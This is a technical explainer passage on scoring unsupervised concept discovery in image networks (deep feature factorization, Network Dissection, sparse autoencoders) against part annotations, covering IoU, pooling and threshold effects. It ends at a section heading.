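# Scoring unsupervised concept discovery in vision networks against part annotations

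## What is compared: heat maps, part masks and intersection over union

Unsupervised concept discovery is a group of methods for finding out what an image-recognition network represents internally. The methods search the network's activity for patterns that recur across many images, without a list of things to look for. Somebody therefore has to check afterwards whether the patterns correspond to anything a person would recognise. A common check compares the patterns with parts of objects, such as heads, wheels and legs.

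Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, ran about 140 photographs of cows through a network, and their method returned three patterns, called factors. Each factor has a heat map for every photograph, which is a grid of numbers showing how strongly the factor is present at each place. The heat maps split a typical cow into regions around the head, over the neck and torso, and over the legs, though the paper also shows a failure. The researchers turned the heat maps into masks and measured how far these overlapped with part masks that people had drawn by hand. The overlap was 40.53% for the head, 59.48% for the neck and torso, and 21.57% for the legs.

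The low score for legs could come from the network representing legs badly, from coarse heat maps, from the cutoff that turned them into masks, or from the way the annotators outlined a leg. To separate these explanations, one has to know exactly what is being compared.

### Activations and patch tokens

A convolutional neural network processes an image in layers. The image is a grid of pixels with three numbers at each position, for red, green and blue. Each convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over the grid it receives and outputs a new grid, with one number per filter at each position. These numbers are the layer's activations, and the list of them at one position is a feature vector. Collins and colleagues write the whole output, also called a feature map, as a block of size h × w × c, for height, width and number of channels. Pooling operations replace several neighbouring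 positions with one, so h and w shrink through the network, while c in deep layers is often 256 or 512. One position in a deep layer therefore corresponds to a patch of pixels.

There are two ways to slice such a block. A single channel at all positions is a small greyscale picture of where one filter, or unit, responds. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) scores units in this form. All channels at a single position make up the feature vector of one patch. Deep Feature Factorization collects these vectors from every position of every image and looks for k directions in the c-dimensional space that together account for most of the data. The user chooses k beforehand. Each direction is a factor, and its heat map shows how much of that direction each vector contains.

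Many newer methods start from a vision transformer instead. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts an image of H × W pixels into square patches with sides of P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² patches. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with P = 16 gives a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, and adding a second vector that encodes the patch's position produces a patch token. The layers then update all tokens together. Once they are put back on their grid, the output patch tokens can be used like the feature vectors of a convolutional network, with two differences. The transformer also has a classification token, which has no position in the image and therefore no cell in a heat map. And its attention layers let every token draw on every other one, so the vector at a cow's ear may carry information from the far side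 of the image.

*CFM* (Wittenmayer et al., 2026) builds heat maps from tokens of this kind. It passes each patch token separately through a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. An item's heat map shows its strength at each position in the grid.

None of these steps needs a part label. Collins and colleagues used annotated data only for evaluation, whereas the strongest method they compared against, a compositional model that scored 41.55% on cow heads, had learned from annotated parts. Only the discovery step is unsupervised, though. Their network had learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into object classes, so they call their segmentation weakly supervised. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) removes this supervision too. It starts from DINOv2, a network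 trained on images without labels, and learns its concepts without class labels, part annotations or text. In both projects, someone still has to decide which factor goes with which part name, but only after the factors are fixed, so the annotations affect the score without affecting the factors.

### Four sets of annotations

Part annotation is slow and expensive, so researchers often reuse the same few datasets. The *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) paper reports 5 object categories with part annotations in Cityscapes Panoptic-Parts, 20 in PASCAL-Part, 75 in PACO, 80 in ADE20K and 158 in PartImageNet.

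**PASCAL-Part** adds part masks to PASCAL VOC 2010, a standard image set with 20 object classes. Chen, Mottaghi and colleagues introduced it in *Detect What You Can* (2014) to help detect animals that are bent, half hidden or far away. Their experiments covered six animal classes and used boxes around the head, torso and legs instead of the masks. The dataset's web page, *pascal parts*, gives 10,103 training and validation images and lists parts for 16 classes, all except boat, chair, dining table and sofa. A cow has 19 parts, including two horns, a muzzle and eight pieces of leg (upper and lower, front and back, left and right). Other lists are less detailed. A motorbike has wheels, a handlebar, a saddle and headlights, but no engine or frame. According to the page, users can merge small parts into larger ones, such as eyes, ears and nose into "head", and the three cow labels above are merged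 labels of this kind. Collins and colleagues also dropped images with objects marked as difficult or truncated, which left them 104 to 675 images per class.

**PartImageNet** (He, Yang and colleagues, 2021) is larger and coarser. It has about 24,000 images from 158 ImageNet classes, grouped into 11 super-categories such as quadruped, bird and car. Each super-category has one short part list, for a total of 40 part classes. Annotators drew the masks, inspectors checked a random subset, and examiners reviewed most of the images and sent back those that fell short. A quadruped has only a head, a body, feet and a tail. Horns count as part of the head because only some mammals have them. The dataset excludes images with more than one suitable object. He, Yang and colleagues concede that no rule can make all annotators agree on where a head stops and a body begins, so even a perfect method would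 disagree with some of the masks along that boundary.

Unlike the other sets, **CUB-200-2011** marks parts with points instead of masks. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, clicked on each of 15 parts in every image or marked it as not visible. The median of the five clicks became the part's location. A click on the beak does not show how far the beak extends, so these labels can't be used to compute an overlap. Pardyl and colleagues instead measure how precisely the keypoints can be predicted from the concepts, and how consistently a concept's location falls on the same keypoint. Caltech warns on the dataset's page that its images overlap with ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet may have been trained on some of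 the test images.

Bau and colleagues built **Broden** by combining five labelled datasets, including PASCAL-Part, so that they could compare a unit with objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours as well as parts. It has 234 part classes, drawn from PASCAL-Part and ADE, with an average of 854 images per class. They merged synonyms, ignored distinctions such as left and top, and kept only labels with at least 10 images. A black pixel that PASCAL-Part assigns to a cat's left front leg is therefore labelled "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden, and a unit that responded only to front legs would be scored against legs of every kind. More generally, Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit matching a concept absent from Broden will not score well, however clear the concept is to a person.

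### Precision, recall and IoU

Once a heat map has become a mask, every pixel in an image falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) lie in both the factor's mask and the part mask. False positives (FP) lie only in the factor's mask, false negatives (FN) only in the part mask, and the rest lie in neither. Three ratios follow:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the factor's mask that lies on the part.
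- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the part that the factor's mask reaches. Summed over all images, this is what Collins and colleagues call coverage.
- Intersection over union, IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN), the pixels in both masks divided by the pixels in either.

Suppose a cow's head takes up 1,000 pixels, the factor's mask takes up 1,500, and they share 800. Precision is 800/1,500 = 0.53 and recall is 800/1,000 = 0.80. The union holds 1,500 + 1,000 − 800 = 1,700 pixels, so IoU is 800/1,700 = 0.47. IoU is lower than both because its denominator includes both kinds of error, the 700 mask pixels outside the head and the 200 head pixels that the mask misses. Dividing the union by the overlap gives 1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1, so IoU can never exceed the lower of precision and recall.

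Masks with opposite errors can have the same IoU. If a head covers 1,000 pixels, a 500-pixel mask entirely inside it has precision 1 and recall 0.5, while a 2,000-pixel mask that contains the whole head has precision 0.5 and recall 1. Both have an IoU of 0.5, though one factor might be picking out the muzzle and the other the head and neck. IoU also doesn't depend on where the errors lie. In *From Formulas to Protocols*, Pang and Zhao (2026) rearranged the correct and incorrect areas of synthetic masks into four layouts while holding all the pixel counts fixed, and the average IoU was 0.275 for each layout. This matters for a part score because a spill from the head onto the neck suggests something different about a factor than a spill of equal size onto a fence.

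### One score for many images

With many images there are two natural ways to combine the counts. Dataset-wide IoU adds up the intersections and the unions over all images and divides once at the end, ΣIᵢ / ΣUᵢ, where Iᵢ and Uᵢ are the intersection and union in image i. The alternative computes Iᵢ/Uᵢ for each image and takes the mean. Here are two photographs, one a close-up and the other of a cow across a field, under two hypothetical factors:

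| | Close-up (I / U) | Distant cow (I / U) | Dataset-wide IoU | Mean of per-image IoUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor A | 9,000 / 10,000 = 0.90 | 10 / 200 = 0.05 | 9,010 / 10,200 = 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Factor B | 2,000 / 10,000 = 0.20 | 90 / 100 = 0.90 | 2,090 / 10,100 = 0.21 | 0.55 |

Factor A has by far the higher dataset-wide score but the lower mean per-image IoU. The dataset-wide score is an average of the per-image IoUs weighted by the size of each image's union, so the close-up almost entirely determines it.

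Wang, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*, object to the pooled version on this ground. The PASCAL VOC challenge adopted it in 2008 to replace a pixel accuracy that ignored false positives, and many other benchmarks followed. When Wang and colleagues trained 15 segmentation networks and tested them on 12 datasets, the pooled scores were typically higher than the per-image ones, although the ranking of the networks changed little. That is some comfort for comparisons between methods. It is less help to someone who wants to know what an IoU of 0.4 amounts to. (The "mean" in the common abbreviation mIoU usually refers to a mean over classes, and it leaves open how the images were combined.)

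Images that do not contain the part need a separate scoring rule. If a head factor responds to a photograph showing only a cow's hindquarters, pooling adds those pixels to the union and nothing to the intersection. A per-image mean must either give the image a zero or skip it. In Pang and Zhao's synthetic benchmark, a fifth of the true masks were empty. The same predictions, which missed the small components, scored 0.552 as a per-image mean with a zero whenever both masks were empty, 0.689 when such images were skipped, and 0.936 when pooled. Bau and colleagues pool, but sum only over images that have at least one label of the same category, so a unit scored against a part is not penalized for responding in images without part labels.

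Collins and colleagues also define their score as dataset-wide IoU. However, their table for cows and horses is headed "Avg. IoU", and it is not clear whether those figures are pooled or averaged over images.

### From activations to a score

Put in order, the procedure behind a figure such as 21.57% for cow legs runs as follows:

1. Run the images through the network and keep the activations of one layer.
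2. Factorize the activations into k factors, each with a heat map for every image.
3. Bring heat maps and part masks to a common resolution, the scoring grid, usually by enlarging the heat maps.
4. Apply a threshold, so that each heat map becomes a mask.
5. Decide which factor to score against which part label. This is the matching, and either a fixed rule or a person looking at a few heat maps can do it.
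6. Count pixels and compute IoU, pooled or image by image.

Every step involves a choice that can change the score without any change to the network. When Pang and Zhao lowered a cutoff from 0.5 to 0.25 and changed nothing else, one of their four types of synthetic prediction went from last place to first, with its IoU rising from 0.380 to 0.792. The discussion below covers the factorization first, then the threshold, then the matching by rule or by hand. It then turns to the resolution of the heat maps and the granularity of the annotations (how finely they divide an object), because these limit what any threshold or matching can achieve. Controls come last because they require a finished score for comparison.

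## How activations are factorized into heat maps

Deep Feature Factorization uses non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates a large table of non-negative numbers by the product of two much smaller ones. Researchers used NMF on audio recordings, documents and photographs of faces before Collins and colleagues applied it to the activations of a trained network.

### From photographs to one matrix

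The method needs non-negative activations. Many convolutional networks produce them because they pass each layer's output through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(x, 0), which turns every negative number into zero.

Collins and colleagues flatten each image's h × w × c block of activations into a matrix with h·w rows and c columns, so that each row is the feature vector of one patch. They then stack the matrices of all n images into a single matrix A. NMF then looks for two non-negative matrices whose product comes close to it:

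A ≈ HW, where A is (n·h·w) × c, H is (n·h·w) × k and W is k × c.

The k rows of W are the factors. Each row of H holds the amounts of the k factors that best reconstruct one patch. Each column of H therefore gives the amount of one factor in every patch of every image. Putting the numbers in a column back in their grid positions produces n heat maps for that factor.

Suppose the 140 or so cow photographs measure 224 × 224 pixels and go through VGG-19, an image classifier, up to its last convolutional layer, conv5_4. By then, four pooling steps have reduced the grid to 14 × 14, with 512 channels. Each photograph contributes 196 rows, so A is 27,440 × 512, or about 14 million numbers. At k = 3, H is 27,440 × 3 and W is 3 × 512. Together they contain about 84,000 numbers, 0.6% as many as A. With so few numbers, the factors can fit the data well only if they capture patterns that many patches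 share.

Flattening discards the layout of the images, so NMF has no information about which patches are neighbours, or even which come from the same photograph. If someone shuffled the rows of A, NMF would return the same factors with the rows of H shuffled to match. When a heat map shows a compact blob over a cow's head, the blob is compact because the network gives neighbouring patches similar feature vectors. Stacking also means that all the images share one set of factors, so there is no need to match factors between photographs.

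### Solving for H and W

NMF minimizes the squared error

‖A − HW‖² = Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − (HW)ᵢⱼ)², subject to H ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0.

Collins and colleagues use the multiplicative updates that Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, analysed. Both matrices start from non-negative values, and the algorithm then alternates between two rules:

H ← H ∘ (AWᵀ) / (HWWᵀ)

W ← W ∘ (HᵀA) / (HᵀHW)

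The multiplication ∘ and the division both work entry by entry. Lee and Seung place their data in columns, so their H and W are swapped. The first rule is gradient descent with a particular step size. The gradient of half the squared error with respect to H is HWWᵀ − AWᵀ, and subtracting it from H with a step size of H / (HWWᵀ) for each entry gives the rule above. Each update multiplies every entry by a ratio of non-negative numbers, so no entry can turn negative. Once HW equals A, the ratio is 1 and the entries stop changing.

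Lee and Seung proved that the error never rises under these rules. They claimed only a local optimum, not the best possible factorization, because the problem is convex in H alone and in W alone but not in both together. But according to *Descent methods for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2008), the updates may reduce the error too little or get stuck at a point that is not even stationary.

The solution also has no fixed scale. Multiplying a column of H by ten and dividing the matching row of W by ten leaves HW unchanged. Until W is normalized, the heat maps of two factors therefore have no common unit, and comparing the strength of a head factor with that of a leg factor means little.

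### Why the factors add

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the older way to summarize a matrix with k directions. It minimizes the same squared error, but it requires perpendicular directions and allows negative numbers. A small invented example shows the effect on heat maps. Take three patches and two channels, with NMF directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and PCA directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), computed without subtracting the mean:

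| Patch | Activations | Amounts of the two NMF factors | Amounts of the two PCA components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | (4, 0) | 4 and 0 | 2.83 and 2.83 |
| Torso | (0, 4) | 0 and 4 | 2.83 and −2.83 |
| Neck | (2, 2) | 2 and 2 | 2.83 and 0 |

Both methods reproduce the activations exactly. NMF gives a head map and a torso map that overlap at the neck. PCA gives one map that is equally strong everywhere and another that is positive on the head and negative on the torso. PCA rebuilds the torso by subtracting the second component from the first, so neither component can be read as "torso" on its own. NMF cannot subtract factors, so each one has to be something present in a patch to some degree.

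Non-negativity alone does not guarantee a unique factorization, though. Suppose the activations are instead (3, 1) for the head and (1, 3) for the torso, and still (2, 2) for the neck. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) still fit perfectly, and the head patch then contains 3 of the first factor and 1 of the second. But the directions (3, 1) and (1, 3) also fit perfectly, and with them the head patch contains none of the second factor. The torso factor's heat map therefore covers the head in only one of the two solutions, even though both have the same error.

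The original activations allowed no such freedom because they contained zeros. Since H and W have no negative entries, a zero in A must be a sum of zeros. On their poster, Collins and colleagues give this as a reason why ReLU networks suit NMF, because the problem becomes less ill-posed as the activations contain more exact zeros. HW only approximates real activations, so I expect zeros to narrow the set of possible solutions but not to leave only one.

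Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, compared NMF and PCA on the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained to recognise scenes. They extracted 448 directions with each method and labelled them by the overlap procedure of Bau and colleagues. Of the NMF directions, 372 matched some label with an IoU above 0.04, compared with 183 for PCA, and 127 of the PCA matches were textures. Only 9 NMF directions and 5 PCA directions matched parts, so the result mostly concerns scenes and objects. It is also weak evidence about small k. The layer has 512 channels, so at k = 512 NMF can trivially reconstruct the activations perfectly by making each factor a single channel. The 448 factors may be close to that solution, and the plain channels did about as well, with 414 matches out of 512.

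### What the user chooses

The choice of layer determines what the feature vectors represent and how large the heat maps are. One block earlier in VGG-19, the grid is 28 × 28 instead of 14 × 14, but the features are less abstract. Collins and colleagues compared layers on five sets from iCoseg, where each set shows the same objects on a single occasion. Agreement with hand-drawn parts differed clearly between blocks of layers, but within a block it did not change steadily with depth. Factors from ResNet-101 agreed with the parts distinctly less than those from the VGG networks.

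Vision transformers pose a further problem because their activations include negative numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, cautions that preprocessing these activations to suit NMF may distort their structure. The usual remedy is semi-NMF, which allows negative entries in W but not in H. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) uses NMF for ResNets and semi-NMF for transformers. Semi-NMF heat maps still contain no negative values, but two factors present in the same patch can partly cancel, which weakens the case for reading each one separately.

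The number of factors, k, determines how finely the method divides the images. In the gymnast photographs, the single factor at k = 1 covered most of her body. At k = 2 the factors separated her midsection from her limbs, at k = 3 they separated her arms from her legs, and at k = 4 a new factor covered the beam. In photographs of the Statue of Liberty, one factor covered the torch, head and base at k = 2, and the base had its own factor at k = 3. Collins and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy of clusters in feature space.

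The factorization is run separately for each value of k, and the algorithm does not force the factors at k = 3 to subdivide those at k = 2. The orderly splitting is therefore some evidence about the features, although the factors do not form a strict tree. At k = 4, an automatic rule labelled one elephant factor as torso, back and head together, while two other factors had the labels "head" and "torso". The value of k with the highest IoU depends on the annotations as well as the features.

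At k = 1 the non-negativity constraint makes no difference, since the best single direction for a non-negative matrix is already non-negative. The factor is the direction that accounts for the most squared activation, and Collins and colleagues warn that it may highlight the background instead of the object. They also used k = 1 to draw boxes around the main object in photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007. Of these boxes, 79% matched a true one for cats, 4% for chairs and 42.87% on average over 20 classes. A box can also miss because the heat map is coarse or covers only half the object, so these figures don't measure how often the factor landed on the background.

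Some researchers automate the choice of k. *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) tries every value from 6 to 16 and rewards factors whose strongest patches come mostly from one class. The discovery step therefore uses class labels.

The factors depend on the image set because each factor is a pattern that recurs within it. Five photographs of the Taj Mahal were enough to separate parts of the building. The squared error is summed over all patches, so a pattern that fills many patches or produces large activations influences the factors more than a rare or faint one. A cow's tail, for example, occupies very few cells of a 14 × 14 grid, so a factor devoted to it would barely reduce the error.

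A direction shared across images may not have the same meaning in each one. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) object that the same factor from an NMF-based method may highlight a guitar's body in one image and its fretboard in another. In their reversed procedure, a language model proposes concept names, CLIP (a network trained on images and captions) maps where each name fits, and the algorithm learns only W, using these maps as a fixed H.

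The last choice is initialization, which papers often mention only in passing. Different starting values can lead to different local optima, which is why the IoU that Collins and colleagues measured varied between repeated runs. *An Exterior Method for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) tests nine starting schemes for each of nine algorithms. *FACE* (2025) computes its starting matrices from a singular value decomposition of the data, which makes convergence faster and more stable. A fixed start makes a run repeatable, but other starts may still lead to different factors.

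### Units, latents and prototypes

Researchers score heat maps from several other sources in much the same way as those from factorization. The simplest source is a single unit, whose heat map is one column of A reshaped to the spatial grid. Conv5_4 provides 512 of these maps per image, without requiring a factorization or a choice of k.

Sparse autoencoders produce a heat map for each latent. For a patch token x, the autoencoder computes latents z = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b)) and reconstructs the token as a sum of dictionary directions weighted by z, plus a constant. As in semi-NMF, the weights are non-negative, while the directions can have components of either sign. But the dictionary usually has thousands of directions, and a single encoder pass computes the weights. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) reports that latents often correspond to an object part, a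 texture or an element of a scene.

Most of these autoencoders process each patch separately, as NMF does. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) argues that this breaks up concepts that span many patches, and proposes an encoder that also uses each patch's neighbours. A fragmented map would have lower recall against a part mask even if the latent responded only to that part.

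The dictionaries also change from run to run, so until more consistent methods are common, a part score for a latent describes a single training run. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) found the best pairing of directions between runs with different random seeds, and the average cosine similarity was about 0.5 for one common design. The paper takes this to mean that roughly half the concepts return, though the average would be the same if every direction had turned by 60 degrees. Its proposed remedy looked much more stable, but *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) points out that the runs all started from the same cluster centres, so the comparison could not establish stability. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder pass with a separate optimization for each sample, and reports dictionaries 17.6% more consistent across seeds than the average of six autoencoder designs.

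DisParQ, the method of Pardyl and colleagues, uses a dictionary of 1,024 prototypes, which are learned reference vectors in feature space. For each image it works in three steps:

1. Compare the feature vector at every position with every prototype. The closer the two vectors, the larger the prototype's share of that position, and the shares at each position add up to 1.
2. Average each prototype's share over the image and keep the 16 highest.
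3. Recompute the shares among those 16 and give each position to the prototype with the largest share.

A separate code, called an attribute, records how a particular wheel or beak differs from its prototype. During training, a decoder predicts DINOv2's summary vector for the whole image from the concepts, their positions and their attributes. Additional terms in the training objective favour coherent regions, which explains some of the tidiness of DisParQ maps but none of the tidiness of DFF maps.

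### Overlapping and exclusive maps

In DisParQ's maps, every position belongs to exactly one concept. With maps from DFF, single units and sparse autoencoders, a patch may fall inside several masks or none. In the ResNet18 experiment with 448 directions, Doumanoglou and colleagues found that an average patch activated 8.89 PCA detectors and 1.79 NMF detectors. At least one detector fired on 75% of patches for PCA and 51% for NMF, so the remaining patches in each case fell outside every mask.

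Whether concept maps can overlap affects the scores they can reach. Suppose a head covers 1,000 pixels, the muzzle inside it covers 200, and both are annotated. Two overlapping factors can each reach an IoU of 1. With exclusive maps, a perfect muzzle concept leaves the head concept with at most 800 of its 1,000 pixels, which limits its IoU to 0.80. If a dictionary divides the head evenly among four exclusive concepts, none of them can score above 0.25 on "head" unless the evaluator merges them first.

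Exclusive maps also have to assign the grass and the sky to a concept, while overlapping maps can leave those pixels unassigned. If a concept's map stops at the cow's outline, leaving out the background improves its score only through higher precision.

Collins and colleagues turn each DFF factor's heat map into a mask separately, using a cutoff taken from that factor's own values. Rescaling a factor therefore leaves its mask unchanged, and masks can overlap. Keeping only the strongest factor at each patch would make the maps exclusive, but the result would depend on the arbitrary scaling of H and W.

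## How the threshold turns a heat map into a mask and limits the score

IoU compares masks, so each heat map needs a cut-off to turn it into a mask. The cut-off determines the mask's size, which limits how high the score can be, wherever the mask lies.

### Rules for choosing the cut-off

Collins and colleagues pool all the heat maps of one factor and find the 75th percentile of their values. Each mask contains the pixels at or above that percentile. The masks should therefore cover about a quarter of all pixels in the image set, but the share can vary between photographs. A head factor's mask might fill half of a close-up of a cow and be empty in a photograph where the cow has turned away.

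In Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues set a much stricter threshold for each unit, so that only 0.5% of its activations, over all positions in all images, lie above it.

*CFM* computes its locality score from the region where a concept is active. Its sparse autoencoder allows about 12 of 8,192 concepts to be active on each patch, so the average concept is active on about 0.15% of patches. The sparsity setting thus restricts the active region, much as a threshold would.

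A cut-off can also be based on activation mass, which is the sum of all the values in a heat map. One such rule keeps the strongest positions until together they hold 90% of the mass. If ten positions in a map of 100 hold 90% of the mass, the mask has ten positions. If all 100 values are equal, the mask has 90. A 75th-percentile rule is meant to keep 25 in both cases.

Pardyl and colleagues avoid a threshold by assigning each position to its strongest concept, so the areas of the concepts in an image add up to the whole image. With at most 16 concepts per image, the average area is at least a sixteenth of the image, or about 6%. The number of concepts therefore also influences mask size.

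### The highest score a mask can reach

Let *a* be the fraction of all pixels that a factor's masks cover, and *p* the fraction that the part masks cover. The intersection can't be larger than the smaller of the two areas, and the union can't be smaller than the larger one. For dataset-wide IoU this gives

IoU ≤ min(a, p) / max(a, p).

The score reaches this limit when one set of pixels lies entirely inside the other. For example, if cows' tails fill 2% of the pixels (p = 0.02) and the mask covers 25% (a = 0.25), the limit is 0.02/0.25 = 0.08. Even a factor that is strongest on exactly the tail pixels can't score higher, because the 75th-percentile rule adds another 23% of the pixels to the mask.

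A perfect score is possible only if a = p, so the 75th-percentile rule favours parts that fill about a quarter of the pixels. In the PASCAL-Part results of Collins and colleagues, a car factor labelled "wheel" at k = 2 has an IoU of 10%, which would be the highest possible score if wheels filled 2.5% of the pixels. On aeroplanes, one factor consistently found the wheels but still had a low IoU, which Collins and colleagues attribute to the coarse heat map. The threshold alone could also have produced a low score. If the wheels filled 0.5% of the pixels, the IoU could not exceed 2% at any resolution.

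The threshold also limits the score for large objects, because it makes the mask too small to cover them. At k = 1, the single factor for the Taj Mahal photographs overlapped with the whole building by 41%, while a supervised method whose masks could be any size reached 91%. If the building filled half of the pixels, DFF could not have scored above 50%.

The cow scores are highest for the neck and torso and lowest for the legs, but the threshold need not be the cause of this order, because some parts are harder to outline than others. The compositional model trained on annotated parts did not use this threshold, and its scores were in the same order (61%, 42% and 31%).

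Rearranging the inequality also gives a way to check a published score. If the masks covered a quarter of the pixels and the 40.53% for cow heads is a dataset-wide IoU, then the heads must fill at least 0.4053 × 0.25, or about 10%, of the pixels in the dataset. If they fill less, either the masks were smaller than the rule implies or the score is an average over images, to which this limit does not apply.

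### The score of a random mask

Now suppose that the mask has nothing to do with the part. A fraction *a* of the part's pixels then falls inside the mask by luck, so the intersection is ap and the union is a + p − ap. Over many pixels, the dataset-wide IoU will be close to

ap / (a + p − ap).

The table gives the limit and the chance score for four part sizes, first with the 25% masks of Deep Feature Factorization and then with the 0.5% masks of Network Dissection.

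| Part's share of pixels (p) | Highest IoU, a = 0.25 | Chance IoU, a = 0.25 | Highest IoU, a = 0.005 | Chance IoU, a = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.003 |
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.019 | 0.25 | 0.004 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.077 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.158 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

With a 25% mask, an IoU of 0.08 is the highest possible score for a part that fills 2% of the pixels. For a part that fills 10%, it is about what a random mask would get, and for a part that fills 30%, it is about half of what a random mask would get. A reader who has the IoU but neither *a* nor *p* can't tell these cases apart.

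The chance score is also easy to beat. Photographers tend to put the animal in the middle, so a blob in the centre of every image, placed without any information about parts, would score higher than a random mask.

### When most of a heat map is zero

The 75th-percentile rule fails if more than three quarters of a factor's values are exactly zero, because the 75th percentile is then also zero. Collins and colleagues exclude a pixel only if its value is *lower* than the percentile, and no value in a non-negative heat map is lower than zero. Read literally, the rule would put every pixel of every image into the mask. The factor would then cover 100% of every part, and its IoU with each part would equal *p*.

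Whether this happens depends on how the factorization ends. The released implementation starts from positive random numbers, and a multiplicative update sets an entry to exactly zero only if its patch has no activation in any channel that the factor uses. Otherwise an unwanted entry only shrinks. If it halves at every update, it is about a millionth of its original size after 20 updates and about 10⁻⁶⁰ of that size after 200, the default maximum. A computer working in single precision will normally store a number that small as zero. The same factor could therefore have a sensible mask after a short run and a useless one after a long run.

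If the tiny values survive, the mask covers a quarter of the pixels as intended, but some of those pixels are meaningless. If a tail factor is really present at 5% of the positions, the mask also includes another 20% of the positions, where the largest near-zero values fall. Which values are largest can depend on the random start and the number of updates. Computing the percentile after enlarging the heat maps leaves fewer exact zeros, because interpolation spreads positive values into neighbouring pixels.

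Network Dissection's rule has the same problem with very sparse heat maps, since it too keeps values equal to the cut-off. If a latent is active on 0.15% of patches, the average for *CFM*, its top 0.5% consists mostly of zeros. The cut-off is then zero, and the mask covers the whole dataset. Keeping only values strictly above the cut-off shrinks the mask to the 0.15% of patches where the latent is active. A rule based on activation mass avoids this problem because zeros add nothing to the mass.

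### Network Dissection's scoring procedure

Many later papers score units, factors and latents with the procedure of Bau and colleagues, or with parts of it. It works as follows:

1. Run every image in Broden through the network and record the activation map Aₖ(x) of each unit k on each image x.
2. Find the cut-off Tₖ for which P(aₖ > Tₖ) = 0.005, where aₖ ranges over the unit's activations at all positions in all images.
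3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the annotation by bilinear interpolation, with each value placed at the centre of the region of the image that influences it. Call the result Sₖ(x).
4. Form the mask Mₖ(x) from the pixels where Sₖ(x) ≥ Tₖ.
5. For every concept c, compute the dataset-wide IoU between the masks and the annotation L꜀(x), using only images that have some label of the same category as c.
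6. Call the unit a detector for c if the IoU is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, keep the one with the highest IoU.
7. Count the distinct concepts that have a detector in the layer. This count, called the number of unique detectors, is the layer's interpretability score.

The activation threshold in step 2 turns a heat map into a mask, and the detector threshold of 0.04 in step 6 turns an IoU into a yes or no.

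The activation cut-off comes from the small grid, but the unit's mask comes from the enlarged map, so the mask's share of pixels isn't exactly 0.5%. A strong, isolated response produces a larger mask than a weak one. If a single position is surrounded by zeros, its mask covers about 0.6 times the area of one grid cell when its activation is twice the cut-off, and about 2.7 cells when it is ten times the cut-off. *Net2Vec* (2018) uses the same 0.5% but thresholds before enlarging, so the two methods can produce different masks from the same activations.

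Together, the two thresholds restrict which concepts can have a detector. At a = 0.005, an IoU above 0.04 requires p to be below 0.005/0.04 = 0.125, so a concept that fills more than 12.5% of the pixels can't qualify, even if the unit responds to nothing else. The IoU also can't exceed p/a when p is smaller than a, so a concept must fill more than 0.04 × 0.005, or 0.02%, of the pixels.

Step 5 can change both figures. The 0.5% refers to all of Broden, but a part's score uses only images with part labels. Suppose these make up a fifth of the images. If a unit responds only in them, its masks cover 2.5% of their pixels, and the upper bound on *p* rises to 62.5%. If the unit responds equally everywhere, *a* is still 0.005 in those images and the bound stays at 12.5%.

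The lower bound probably matters more for parts, because *p* includes the images where the part is missing. If a part fills 5% of the picture in 20 of 10,000 images with part labels (20 is twice Broden's minimum), its *p* is 0.0001. A unit whose masks cover 0.5% of the total area of these 10,000 images then can't score above 0.02, so it might not count as a detector for the part even if it responded to the part every time.

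For concepts between the bounds, the precision a unit needs to pass depends on the concept's size. With a = 0.005, an IoU of 0.04 requires an intersection of 0.04(a + p)/1.04. If a concept fills 0.5% of the pixels, a unit passes when only about 8% of its mask lies on the concept. The required share rises to 19% for a concept that fills 2% of the pixels and 81% for one that fills 10%. A unit called a detector may therefore respond almost exclusively to its concept but cover only a small part of it, or it may respond mostly to other things.

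*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes the 0.04 as surprisingly low and unexplained, and notes that even the best example units reach an IoU of only about 30% and that units match only about a quarter of the concepts in the dataset. Mask size accounts for some of this. At a = 0.005, an IoU of 0.30 is possible only for concepts that fill between 0.15% and 1.7% of the pixels. A random mask of that size has an expected score of at most 0.005 for any concept, so 0.04 is at least eight times the chance level. This supports the choice of 0.04 only weakly, because each unit has 1,197 concepts to match, some with very few images, and taking the best of so many makes lucky matches more likely.

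The detector cut-off of 0.04 is not useful with larger masks. At a = 0.25, a random mask is expected to exceed it for any part that fills more than about 4.5% of the pixels. Anyone who adopts the detector cut-off therefore needs to adopt the activation cut-off too, as *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) does.

### What changes when the cut-off moves

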